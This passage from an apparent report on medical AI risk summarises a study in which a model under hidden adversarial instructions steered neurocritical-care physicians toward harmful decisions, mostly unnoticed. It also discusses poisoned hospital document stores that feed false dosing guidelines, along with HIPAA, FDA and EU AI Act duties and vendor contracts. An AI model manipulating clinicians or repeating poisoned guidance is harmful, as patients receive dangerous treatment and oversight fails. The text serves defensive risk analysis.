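All this work would matter less if clinicians usually noticed wrong advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested whether they do in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint published on 7 October 2026. Their 225 participants were physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injury or disease. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI system.

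Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. One set made the model steer them towards correct options, and the other towards harmful options that an expert panel had agreed on in advance.

| Outcome | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

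The percentages cover 2,485 decisions. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation.

The 49% does not estimate the harm from a poisoned store, because the experiment did not involve poisoned documents. The model had a target and could adapt its arguments during the conversation, whereas a false guideline is fixed text that an otherwise helpful model passes on. The study also compared two assistants, so it does not show how often the physicians would have erred without one. On the other hand, these physicians were working in their own field, while a surgeon looking up a kidney dose is often working outside theirs.

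Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Someone who asks a system for a dose has usually not decided on one yet, so they may find errors in the answer harder to notice.

Even clinicians who notice an error may not report it. If 40 clinicians receive the false dose and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, which is more than the share of replies that Saint-Luc's users rated, the chance that the hospital hears from any of them is

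$$1-0.99^{40}\approx0.33$$

A hospital should therefore assume that clinicians acted on the answers it traces, and check each patient's treatment.

### Legal duties in late 2026

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, and vendors that handle patient information for them, to protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction. This duty covers a forged letter in a patient's record but generally not a false dosing guideline, because the guideline contains no patient information, although it may do more harm. The answer log contains patient information, so the hospital has to protect it like any other record.

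Duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images remains a device. A text system that displays its sources may qualify for the exclusion, but a clinician cannot review a guideline that is missing from the store. The FDA's mandatory reporting of device harm does not apply to excluded software, though anyone can still report a problem voluntarily.

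The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that meeting this duty requires a record of which chunks the system retrieved. That is an interpretation, since the Act requires logs that help to identify risks but does not mention chunks. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

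| Rule | Vendor's main duties | Hospital's main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Protect the patient information it handles; report security incidents to the hospital | Protect patient information; record and review system activity | In force |
| FDA device reporting | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Within 10 working days, report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | In force, for devices only |
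| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Build in logging; check training and test data; guard against manipulation | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; use suitable input data; report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Six months of logs may not be enough to trace every affected answer. The *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania was retracted 16 months after publication, so a hospital that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could not have traced answers from the first ten months.

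The Act's data duties also don't fully fit a document store. Its data quality rules cover training, validation and test data, and it describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training set. A retrieved guideline doesn't belong to any of these datasets, but it may count as input data, which the hospital is responsible for to the extent that it controls it. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, a trade article, notes that existing regulatory frameworks do not require tests against deliberate attacks.

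Voluntary security guidance covers document stores more directly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists data poisoning and weaknesses in embedding stores among its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). It recommends tracking where data came from, accepting it only from verified sources, restricting access to the store and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

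### Who is responsible, the vendor or the hospital

Patil and colleagues list unclear accountability among the main risks of medical language models. In the false guideline example, an attacker changed the guideline on the publisher's website, a hospital employee uploaded it, one company's service indexed it and another company's model repeated the dose. The publisher, the hospital and the two companies could each argue that someone else should have caught the change. If a publisher runs both the store and the assistant, its responsibility for the content is clearer, but the hospital still chose the product and may hold the only record of which patients were affected.

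The hospital's contract with its vendor should settle as much as possible before an incident. It should give the hospital access to the retrieval logs and require the vendor to keep old index versions, announce model changes and report a faulty document within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. It should also state who reruns the old questions and who pays for the review. If the vendor reports a missing guideline and the hospital has no access to the logs, the hospital can check its own prescriptions but cannot find out which clinicians received the wrong answer.
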